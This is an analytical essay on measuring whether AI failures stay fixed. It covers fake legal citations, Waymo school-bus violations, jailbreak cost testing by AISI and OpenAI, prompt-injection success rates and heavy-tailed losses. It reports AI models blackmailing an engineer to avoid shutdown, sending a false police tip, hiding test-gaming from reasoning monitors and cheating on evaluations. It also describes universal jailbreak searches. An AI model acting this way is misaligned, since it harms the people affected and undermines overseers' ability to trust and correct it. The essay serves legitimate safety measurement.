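Aviation would have had mixed results on this test. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and checked whether an airline that had experienced one type had less trouble with it later. Airlines generally did not, except in events with a single cause, such as a flight attendant being hurt in turbulence because she isn't in her seat. In those events, earlier problems of one type did reduce later problems of the same type.

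But airlines with a more varied history of causes later had lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan think that variety forces an airline to look for deeper causes instead of blaming the pilot. One executive told them about two seemingly unrelated accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the engine covers, and the engines lost their oil in flight. The airline's investigation traced both accidents to its emphasis on leaving on time. Classifying them only as "pilot error" and "maintenance error" would have hidden that shared cause.

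The benefit of variety applied mainly to specialised airlines. The large general carriers seemed to learn from the experience of the whole industry, including new technology and regulation. A lesson that reaches every airline at once won't show up as one airline learning from its own accidents, so the lack of learning within types is less damaging to the aviation precedent than it seems. Still, supporters of the learning curve can't demand that every failure type disappear after its first report, because flying became much safer without meeting that standard.

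Software's record on individual repairs is better than its reputation. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, matched 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's programs, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related server, with the resulting code changes. They conclude that most fixes did not need fixing themselves. The Mozilla data are less clear, since only 83 of the 292 reports led to a single change. But the count of changes includes failed attempts, because Mozilla's programmers withdraw a patch that fails an automated test and try again.

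One Mozilla report took 85 changes, but it covered 29 separate bug entries about memory corruption. Anyone who treated it as a single flaw would wrongly conclude that programmers had failed to fix it dozens of times. Although the individual repairs lasted, Neuhaus and Plattner found no evidence that programmers were running out of flaws to fix.

Memory-safety flaws also show how a whole class of failure can persist and then decline. In older programming languages such as C, a program can read or overwrite memory it should not touch, which attackers can exploit to take control. Aspen Digital reports that these flaws typically make up about 70% of those Microsoft fixes each year. Thousands of sound patches did not lower that share. In Android, however, the number of these flaws has halved. Aspen Digital links such progress to the move away from memory-unsafe languages. Newer languages such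 as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically, so programmers no longer have to avoid each one themselves.

The OpenBSD studies also found that old code improved while new code did not. The precedent suggests that a class of AI failure can recur for decades even when nearly every individual fix works, and that a change in design can then sharply reduce it.

### Invented citations in court

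Chatbots sometimes make up court cases, and people cite them in court filings. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The story was reported worldwide. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls naively expecting the publicity to keep lawyers from making the same mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to an analysis by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), the American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. People who represent themselves account for even more.

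The trend may now have turned. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, including 462 from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

Some of this decline will disappear as more decisions come to light. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 decisions from the quarter that began on 1 October, so at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions. In mid-December 2025 the database held 690 cases, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It now lists about 944 from before 2026. Perhaps 75 of the additional cases were decided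 in the last two weeks of December, so roughly a fifth of the cases decided by mid-December were missing at the time. The third-quarter figure will probably rise, and it is too early to interpret the fourth-quarter figure.

In Britain the number of known cases of false citations linked to AI is still rising. The barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 76 suspected or confirmed cases by 3 September in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) and 100 eight weeks later in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

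The right measure of exposure would be the number of court documents written with AI, but nobody counts them. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American cases with some 40 million filed since January 2023, or roughly 1 in 42,000. Most of those 40 million cases probably had nothing to do with AI, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the technology fails. Lawyers' use of AI has almost certainly grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of fakes is falling while use grows, the rate per AI-assisted document is falling even faster.

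Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, avoided the problems of late reports and unknown usage. They gave the same 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. By mid-2024, the share had fallen to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be due to chance. Newer models also tend to put more citations in each document, which adds to the number of fakes.

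OpenAI had therefore kept most of the improvement but lost some of it in a later model. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, before the apparent decline in court cases, so Charlotin may still be right about later models. Paid tools may also do better than free ones, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

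Liu and colleagues counted only citations that led to no real case or to a different one, but the failure seems to be changing form. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Jennifer Walker Elrod, the chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements.

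These errors are harder to spot. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that the best automated checker it tested caught all the non-existent cases but only 84% of the cases that a brief had misrepresented. Busy judges and opposing lawyers probably miss more. If AI models have moved from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones, part of the decline in Charlotin's database may be due to a smaller share of errors being reported. "Invented cases" could then have declined as the learning curve predicts, while "false legal authority" continued much as before.

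### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. By 20 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded driverless Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times that school year, or about 1.5 times a week, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

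Waymo claimed improvements on three dates, and the violations continued after each of them.

| Date | Waymo's action | Violations recorded in Austin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Told the district that software updates were in place | 5 by 20 November |
| 17 November | Updated the software again | At least 1 more by 11 December |
| 11 December | Completed the repair under a formal recall | On 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 and 14 January |

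The first row comes from Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the 17 November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The recall was a software update covering 3,067 vehicles. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* gives the dates when the recall was completed and when the next four violations occurred. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* confirms that the district's total had reached 24 by then, and federal investigators list another violation on 14 January.

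The first recurrence therefore came within a day of the recall's completion, though the violation on 11 December may have happened before the new software reached that car. Because schools close for about two weeks over Christmas, the five violations fell in roughly three weeks of school, or 1.7 a week. If the count starts on 20 November instead, there were six in about five school weeks, or 1.2 a week. Neither rate differs reliably from the original 1.5 a week. Five incidents are too few to rule out either a 50% fall or a doubling.

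Violations per week are also a worse measure than violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and Waymo could count those encounters from its own recordings. If its cars met twice as many stopped buses in January as in October, the same weekly number of violations would mean that the failure rate had halved. Waymo said its cars had improved materially, and outsiders could use the encounter count to check that claim.

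Whether the violation on 12 January counts as a repeat depends on how broadly "the same failure" is defined. Waymo said the original fault was that a car might slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that this time the car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

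This was plainly a recurrence of the same broad class of failure, though Waymo could argue that the mechanism was different because the software had worked correctly and a human had made a new mistake. That distinction is useful to the engineers, who would have to repair a different part of the service. But remote assistance is part of the system Waymo sells, and a child crossing the road faces the same danger in both cases. The original fault may also remain, since one of the December videos shows a car that slowed without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed.

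Waymo also tested its cars with Austin's buses in December. *When Training Fails* (The Daily Perspective, late March 2026) reports that violations continued after that too. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so a company can have an excellent overall record and still struggle to remove one well-defined failure.

### How far a fix reaches

Retesting a model on old failures is too easy a test when the developer knows what they were. This is a particular problem for prompt injection, because a developer can train a new model to ignore every hidden instruction that people have reported, and the model will then do well if an evaluator tries the same ones again.

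Evaluators should instead give each new model two sets of attacks, one that the developer has seen and one that uses the same mechanism but is new to the developer. If the success rate falls only on the familiar set, the developer has patched instances. If it falls on both sets over three model generations, the class is shrinking, even if the NCSC is right that it may never disappear. (How much effort attackers need is a separate measurement.)

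Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a different failure. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The paper compares several ways of training Claude models not to do this. Training on situations like those in the test improved the models' scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. The improvement carried over further when the models were taught reasons for behaving well. One successful method was training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, although in the test the model faces the dilemma itself.

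Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on examples of good behaviour reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning, it fell to 3%. About 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test. If developers can prevent failures they didn't train for, and with much less data, the learning-curve forecast becomes more plausible.

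The improvement has also lasted through several releases. According to an Anthropic summary that skybrian excerpts in *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in this test, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided it completely. Haiku 4.5, however, sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip was not a recurrence of blackmail, because the mechanism was different, but it would count as a recurrence if the class were defined as "harmful deception or coercion in pursuit of a task". A perfect score on one well-known test can't rule out such failures.

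A fix can also hide a failure without correcting it. Google described an example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

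An analyst who counted mentions would have reported that the fix had largely worked. To measure whether this failure recurs, evaluators have to examine what the model did, for instance by checking whether its code solves the problem or only passes the tests. The same is true for any fix that changes a model's self-reports.

### What can distort the comparison

Developers often replace an AI model before anyone has had time to learn whether its repairs last. The replacement may seem safer only because people don't know its weaknesses yet. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found such a "honeymoon" in conventional software. In 62% of 700 releases, the wait for the first publicly reported exploitable flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median honeymoon was 110 days. An AI model could spend much of its life in such a period. A long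 time to the first recurrence after a new release is therefore weaker evidence of a fix than the same delay in a model people have been using for a year.

Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing the old and new models after the same amount of use and running the same tests on both. If the new model doesn't repeat the old failure but a close variant appears six months later, they should count the variant as a failure of the original fix. Otherwise, a developer could start each release with a clean record.

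Closer watching, by contrast, makes repairs look worse than they are. Once a school district has complained about driverless cars, its staff have a reason to look for them in its bus footage. Judges who have read about invented citations check more of them. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in court cases involving invented citations, since searchers should then have found many more old cases too. That is reasonable, but courts seldom recheck old filings, so fakes from 2023 could easily have stayed hidden. Researchers could settle the question by running the same citation checker on random samples of filings from each year.

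A repair can also look effective by chance. People tend to report a failure after several incidents close together, and some of those clusters are bad luck. After such a cluster, the incident rate would fall even if the developer did nothing. This is one reason to measure the earlier rate over a long period and to compare the repaired failure with similar ones that nobody tried to fix. Haunschild and Sullivan thought this explanation unlikely for their airline results, because chance should have produced the same decline in accidents with several causes.

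Growth in use raises the number of recurrences even when a fix has worked, so the test compares rates. A drop in use can be just as misleading. Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling, and Waymo refused. If it had agreed, the violations would have stopped almost completely, and nobody would have learned whether the new software worked.

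## Measuring the cost and skill of a successful attack

Failed attacks on AI systems usually go unreported, so a count of known attacks doesn't show how many people tried or how hard they had to work.

Suppose 1,000 people try to get past a chatbot's safeguards one year and 50 succeed. The next year 10,000 people try and 100 succeed. Public reports of successful attacks would probably double, even though the success rate fell from 5% to 1%.

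The effort needed for a successful attack doesn't depend on how many people try. As it rises, it shuts out attackers who lack time, money or skill, and researchers can measure it in a laboratory before anyone is harmed. It doesn't measure harm, though. Healey and Jain found that victims of cyberattacks lost more even as attackers had to work harder.

The learning-curve forecast is that the cost of a successful attack will rise steadily across generations of models, while the software-like forecast is that it will repeatedly rise and fall. Both forecasts begin with a rise, so two measurements aren't enough to distinguish them.

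### Four ways to express the cost

Researchers can report attack cost in any of these forms:

- expert hours until the first success
- money, including wages, computing and replacements for banned accounts
- the lowest level of skill at which people succeed in a reasonable time
- the success rate at a fixed budget of hours, dollars or attempts

Expert hours are easy to understand, but they become misleading when some testers fail. Suppose ten experts get up to 40 hours each. Four succeed after an average of 15 hours, and six run out of time. Reporting 15 hours would leave out the 240 hours spent by the six who failed. The team spent 4 × 15 + 6 × 40 = 300 hours on four successes, or 75 hours per success.

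A success rate at a fixed budget counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Skill is harder to measure because finding an attack and using it are different tasks. A novice might never discover a way past a model's safeguards but could copy someone else's in minutes.

Testers also have to define a successful attack. One rude reply is a trivial failure, so evaluators of dangerous misuse usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful requests. They should also check that the jailbroken model is still useful. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model solved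 10% of the tasks. After further repairs it solved none, though that result applies only to this one jailbreak.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by posing as an attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to make the older model comply with requests related to biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Doing the same with the newer model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

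That is roughly a 40-fold rise. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including better safety training and programs that monitor conversations in real time. But it also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Luck could account for part of the difference, because the time a search takes depends on which ideas a tester happens to try first. Assume that the chance of success is the same in every hour of work. If two models were equally well protected, the probability that the newer one would take at least r times as long to break is

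P = 1 / (1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so P is 1 in 43. The rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. On the same assumption, the 95% range for the true ratio runs from almost no change to more than a thousandfold increase.

The choice of models and topics matters just as much. Xander Davies gave two other comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI.

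| What differs | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart), biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Topic, same model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer, recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

On a single day, the same model could be 30 times as hard to break on one topic as on another. An analyst who measured biological misuse in the newer model and some neglected topic in the older one could find a large improvement even if nothing had improved. Davies thinks this variation explains why people disagree about jailbreaks. A company can truthfully publish impressive results for biology while users post the model's embarrassing replies on other subjects.

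Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much easier to misuse. Users can remove the safeguards, and developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded. AISI and Davies have both seen far less progress in safeguarding these models.

AISI used data from a public attack competition run with the security company Gray Swan to test whether models become harder to trick simply by becoming more intelligent, as some researchers had hoped. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on a test of scientific knowledge. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the large gains to deliberate investment. This is compatible with the learning curve, since aviation also took effort to make safer, but it means that the gains could stop if companies spent less on safeguards.

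Davies called hours of work a "rough metric" and warned that his own team keeps getting better at attacking. As testers improve, the hours they need will understate how much stronger the safeguards have become. But real attackers also improve, so for people worried about them, the time an up-to-date team needs is the more relevant number.

### Whether the rise continued in 2026

In April 2026, AISI researchers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

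In July, AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. This looks like a small-scale version of the sawtooth in the software-like forecast. However, the testers could see the conversation monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules. Outsiders lack that access and would presumably have needed longer.

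These results don't show a further rise in the hours needed after 2025. They don't show a fall either, because the seven-hour result was for biology and the 2026 results were for cybersecurity. If cybersecurity was among the topics that took Davies's team ten minutes, six hours would be a big improvement, but he didn't name those topics.

The evidence for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is more encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company then added protections against them. Here too, the testers had privileged access, so we can't infer from the finding what an outsider would have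 to spend.

Most of the other results for Astra are success rates. Gray Swan tried 1,810 known prompt injections (hidden instructions) on it. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A success rate like this can be converted into a cost. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

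S = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With n = 15, p is about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra. An attacker would need about 33 attempts for an even chance of success against Sol and about 117 against Astra, 3.5 times as many. In reality, some scenarios are much weaker than others, so a sensible attacker would look for those and succeed in fewer attempts.

OpenAI's internal test of hidden instructions suggests a larger improvement. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI also says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

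These figures probably make Astra look somewhat more resistant to attack than it is. Gray Swan's attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra existed, so nobody had adapted them to it. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts in one of its jailbreak tests were designed to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in training. It also ran longer tests in which unfamiliar attacking programs adapted to the model's answers, and Astra did better than earlier models on those too.

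OpenAI's safeguards therefore seem to have become stronger between July and September. Researchers would need a comparable measurement in expert hours to tell whether the rise AISI reported in 2025 has continued, and data from at least one more generation to tell whether it lasts.

The total computing that companies use to search for jailbreaks doesn't measure the effort needed for one successful attack. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but that total covers many methods, not just the work up to the first success. AISI's experts found theirs within hours. The 200,000 GPU-hours reported for Astra cover only part of the search and exclude the computing used by the attacking programs, so the two totals aren't comparable.

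### When attackers get cheaper help

An attack may take more work without becoming more expensive if each hour of work costs less. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Such automation could replace much of the expert labour that AISI had been counting.

Suppose a human expert charges $300 an hour, so the ten minutes of work needed to break the older model costs $50. Breaking the newer model takes 42 times as much effort, but the attacker now uses an AI agent that costs $6 an hour, one-fiftieth of the expert's rate.

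| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Price of an hour | $300 | $6 |
| Cost of the attack | $50 | $42 |

The attack is 16% cheaper even though the safeguards have improved enormously. The price of $6 an hour is realistic for some kinds of work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by people with early access, puts an hour of the model's engineering work below that. But at any price above $7.14 an hour, the newer model would be more expensive to break than the older one. The example also assumes that an agent needs no more hours than the expert, which may not be true of such specialised work.

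AI can also reduce the cost of whatever the attacker does next. AISI measured this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched less than three months later. The quickest run cost about $50.

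Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour. The attack became cheaper because the newer model needed far fewer hours, so an analyst who tracked only the price of computing would have missed the change.

A criminal could not buy the same attack for $168, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were trying to stop them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in all of the exercises on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%, and Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Network owners can also spend $168 to find the way in before a criminal does.

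A criminal who used the public version would need a jailbreak first. If the jailbreak costs J to find, works for n attacks before the developer blocks it, and each attack costs r to run, then

cost per attack = J / n + r

Suppose finding a jailbreak takes six hours of expert work at $300 an hour, or $1,800, and each attack that uses it costs another $168. If the jailbreak lasts for 100 attacks, each one costs $186 in total. If the developer blocks it after a single attack, that attack costs $1,968. Quick detection can therefore raise the cost per attack more than tenfold, even if the jailbreak is no harder to find, although the increase is smaller if close variants of a blocked jailbreak keep working. Developers should therefore also publish how long jailbreaks survive.

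Attackers can also avoid the need for a jailbreak by using an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when one model occasionally refused a task.

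Prices also fell sharply. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, had about the same cyber skills as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a drop of about 45-fold. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices and used other providers for the open-weight models, so the true costs may differ.

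Attacks should be compared by cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, because a low price per attempt is meaningless if the attempts fail. A full run at an easier simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models at cyber tasks.

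The difficulty of an attack should be measured by the easiest route available to the attacker. If a closed model takes a thousand hours to jailbreak but an equally capable open-weight model is free to download, the attacker needs almost no time or money. For cyber skills, strong safeguards on the leading models seem to give defenders several months at most. That can still be enough time to repair important systems, and the safeguards still matter for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

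### What the price of a software flaw shows

Software security has a market price for a successful attack, which AI safety mostly lacks. Brokers buy flaws that the software's makers don't know about, along with working methods of exploiting them, and sell them mainly to governments. The best-known brokers publish what they will pay.

Brokers' offers have risen steeply. Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely in 2015 and up to $2 million in 2019. Another broker, Crowdfense, offered up to $3 million in 2019 and between $5 million and $7 million in 2024. Apple was making its phones harder to hack throughout this period, so the learning-curve explanation for the higher offers is that good attacks had become scarce.

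But prices also rise when demand grows. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, raised its top offer for phone attacks from $200,000 to $20 million. It did so because it wanted the attacks badly or wanted publicity, not because phones had suddenly become a hundred times harder to hack.

Economists would separate these explanations by looking at quantity sold as well as price. If the price rises and brokers buy fewer flaws, flaws have probably become harder to find. If both rise, demand has probably grown. Brokers seldom disclose how much they buy, but Zerodium gave a hint in 2020, when it stopped buying some kinds of iPhone flaw for a few months because it had received too many.

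A falling price would be just as ambiguous. AI searches could put more flaws on the market, making attacks cheaper. They could also help software makers find the same flaws, so that a purchased attack stops working sooner and buyers pay less for it. Advertised offers are also maximum prices, and brokers may pay less.

For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a bounty that a developer pays for a universal jailbreak. The developer sets the amount, so a higher bounty may reflect only a bigger budget. An unclaimed bounty is more informative, but only if many skilled people have tried to claim it. If they fail to win a $50,000 bounty, finding such a jailbreak probably costs them more than that.

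### A test for every generation

Researchers could remove most of these ambiguities by repeating one test on each new generation of models, with rules that they publish beforehand.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Testers | Experts and novices, with the same mix of experience each time |
| Budget | 40 hours and a fixed sum for computing per tester |
| Tools | Anything the money can buy, including the newest AI agents |
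| Access | The same access that an ordinary customer has |
| Topics | The same list every time, including some that developers neglect |
| Attacks | New ones for each model, with old ones in a separate test |
| Success | A universal jailbreak that works on secret requests and leaves the model able to do the task |
| Results | Hours, money and success rate, including every failure |

The fixed sum matters most because testers can buy more AI help as it becomes cheaper, so the success rate goes up unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. Researchers don't need to estimate separately how much cheaper an hour of effort has become.

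Testers need to test the previous model again, with the safeguards it had at release. Otherwise, if the new model takes less time to break, they can't tell whether attackers got better or the safeguards got weaker. Suppose last year's testers needed 10 hours to break the old model. This year's testers, with better tools, need 2 hours for the old model and 10 for the new one. The time needed to break the latest model hasn't changed, which is evidence against the learning curve. But the new safeguards take the same attackers five times as long to break as the old ones, so the developer's improvements have kept pace with the attackers'. The people who repeat the old test must not have broken that model before, because they would remember how.

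OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company already tests each new model against old jailbreaks and also runs new rounds of automated attacks. Retesting the old jailbreaks shows whether repaired failures return, which is a separate measurement. OpenAI's outside testers have more access than customers and gain experience from one launch to the next, which helps them find weaknesses but makes the results hard to compare over time. Companies could keep these testers and pay for a second team that works under fixed rules.

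People should also check automated attackers' successes by hand. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an AI agent might appear to break a safeguard when it has only exploited a mistake in the test.

Ten testers would be enough to detect large changes. If all ten succeed on both models, the formula for crash rates gives a 95% range from the measured ratio divided by 2.4 to the ratio multiplied by 2.4. That range is narrow enough to confirm a fivefold rise but not a doubling. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need about 33 successes per model. At seven hours per success and $300 an hour, testing each model would cost about $70,000. If safeguards improved until each success took 75 hours, the cost would rise to about $740,000 per model, and many testers would need more than the 40 hours allowed.

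## Measuring the worst incidents

Trout and colleagues' index showed incidents per unit of use falling by about 80% in two years, but they also warn that the worst incidents are getting worse. The danger can grow while the incident rate falls if the remaining incidents are more likely to be enormous.

### How a falling rate can hide a growing risk

Statisticians often describe losses of very unequal size with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss counts as 1, the probability that a loss X is larger than x is

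P(X > x) = x^(−α)

The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With an α of 3, a tenfold increase in size makes a loss 1,000 times rarer. With an α of 1.2, it makes a loss only about 16 times rarer, and statisticians call the distribution heavy-tailed. The average loss is α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1.

Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay invoices and counts every loss of at least $1,000 as an incident, measuring losses in units of $1,000. It switches to a better model, and incidents per task fall by 80%. But the company also trusts the new agents with larger accounts, and α falls from 3 to 1.2.

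| Per 10 billion tasks | Old agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Average loss | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Expected total loss | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Losses above $100,000 | 1 | About 800 |

The expected loss per task falls by only 20%, while losses above $100,000 become about 800 times as frequent and losses above $1 million about 50,000 times as frequent.

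The company could easily miss this. The median loss rises only from about $1,260 to $1,780, so a typical incident report looks much the same as before. Over the next 10 million tasks, there is a 45% chance that no loss exceeds $100,000. In that case the company will lose about $725,000 on average, less than half the expected loss with the old agents, and its managers will probably conclude that the new agents are safer.

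Small changes in α also have large effects. If α had fallen to 1.1, the expected loss per task would have risen by almost half. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average recorded loss tends to keep rising as more losses come in. Real losses can't exceed the total there is to lose, so their average is finite, but it depends on a limit that nobody has observed. Insurers particularly dislike such tails because, as Trout and colleagues point out, selling more policies can then add exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums to cover one.

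### Estimating the tail

The usual way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest losses. The analyst chooses a threshold u, takes the k losses above it and calculates

α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

Suppose the threshold is $100,000 and five losses exceed it: $110,000, $130,000, $180,000, $300,000 and $900,000. The natural logarithms of each loss divided by the threshold add up to 4.24, so α is 5/4.24, or about 1.18. The largest loss alone can change whether the risk looks manageable. If it had been $9 million, α would be 0.76, and the average loss implied by the estimate would be infinite. If it hadn't happened, α would be 1.96.

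*Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system* (2026) applies the same kind of estimate to power cuts, using only the large ones. Engineers care about the slope of the tail because, if it continues, it determines the probability of blackouts larger than any on record.

A few dozen large losses are too few to estimate α precisely. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of k, the number of large losses. With 30 losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% range runs from about 0.8 to 1.6. The average large loss would be about 2.6 times the minimum if α were at the top of that range, and infinite if α were at the bottom. If the estimate stayed at 1.2, an analyst would need about 140 large losses to show that α is above 1. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.5 to 1.2 would require more than 300 in each period.

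There may be no losses to analyse for the very worst events. The rule for driverless cars without a fatal crash then gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of catastrophes after n uses without one. After 100 million agent tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million. At that rate, 10 billion tasks a year would lead to about 300 catastrophes a year.

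### Are the worst AI incidents getting worse?

Trout and colleagues support their warning with a series of cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By 2026, AI companies faced a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions or tens of millions. They conclude cautiously that the upper limit of losses "appears to be rising", and that the distribution could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the worst risks.

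A series of examples is much weaker evidence than a fitted distribution. Record losses are normal even when the distribution stays the same, because more incidents mean more chances of a huge one. The largest of n Pareto losses typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so if α is 1.2 and the number of incidents quadruples, the largest loss roughly triples.

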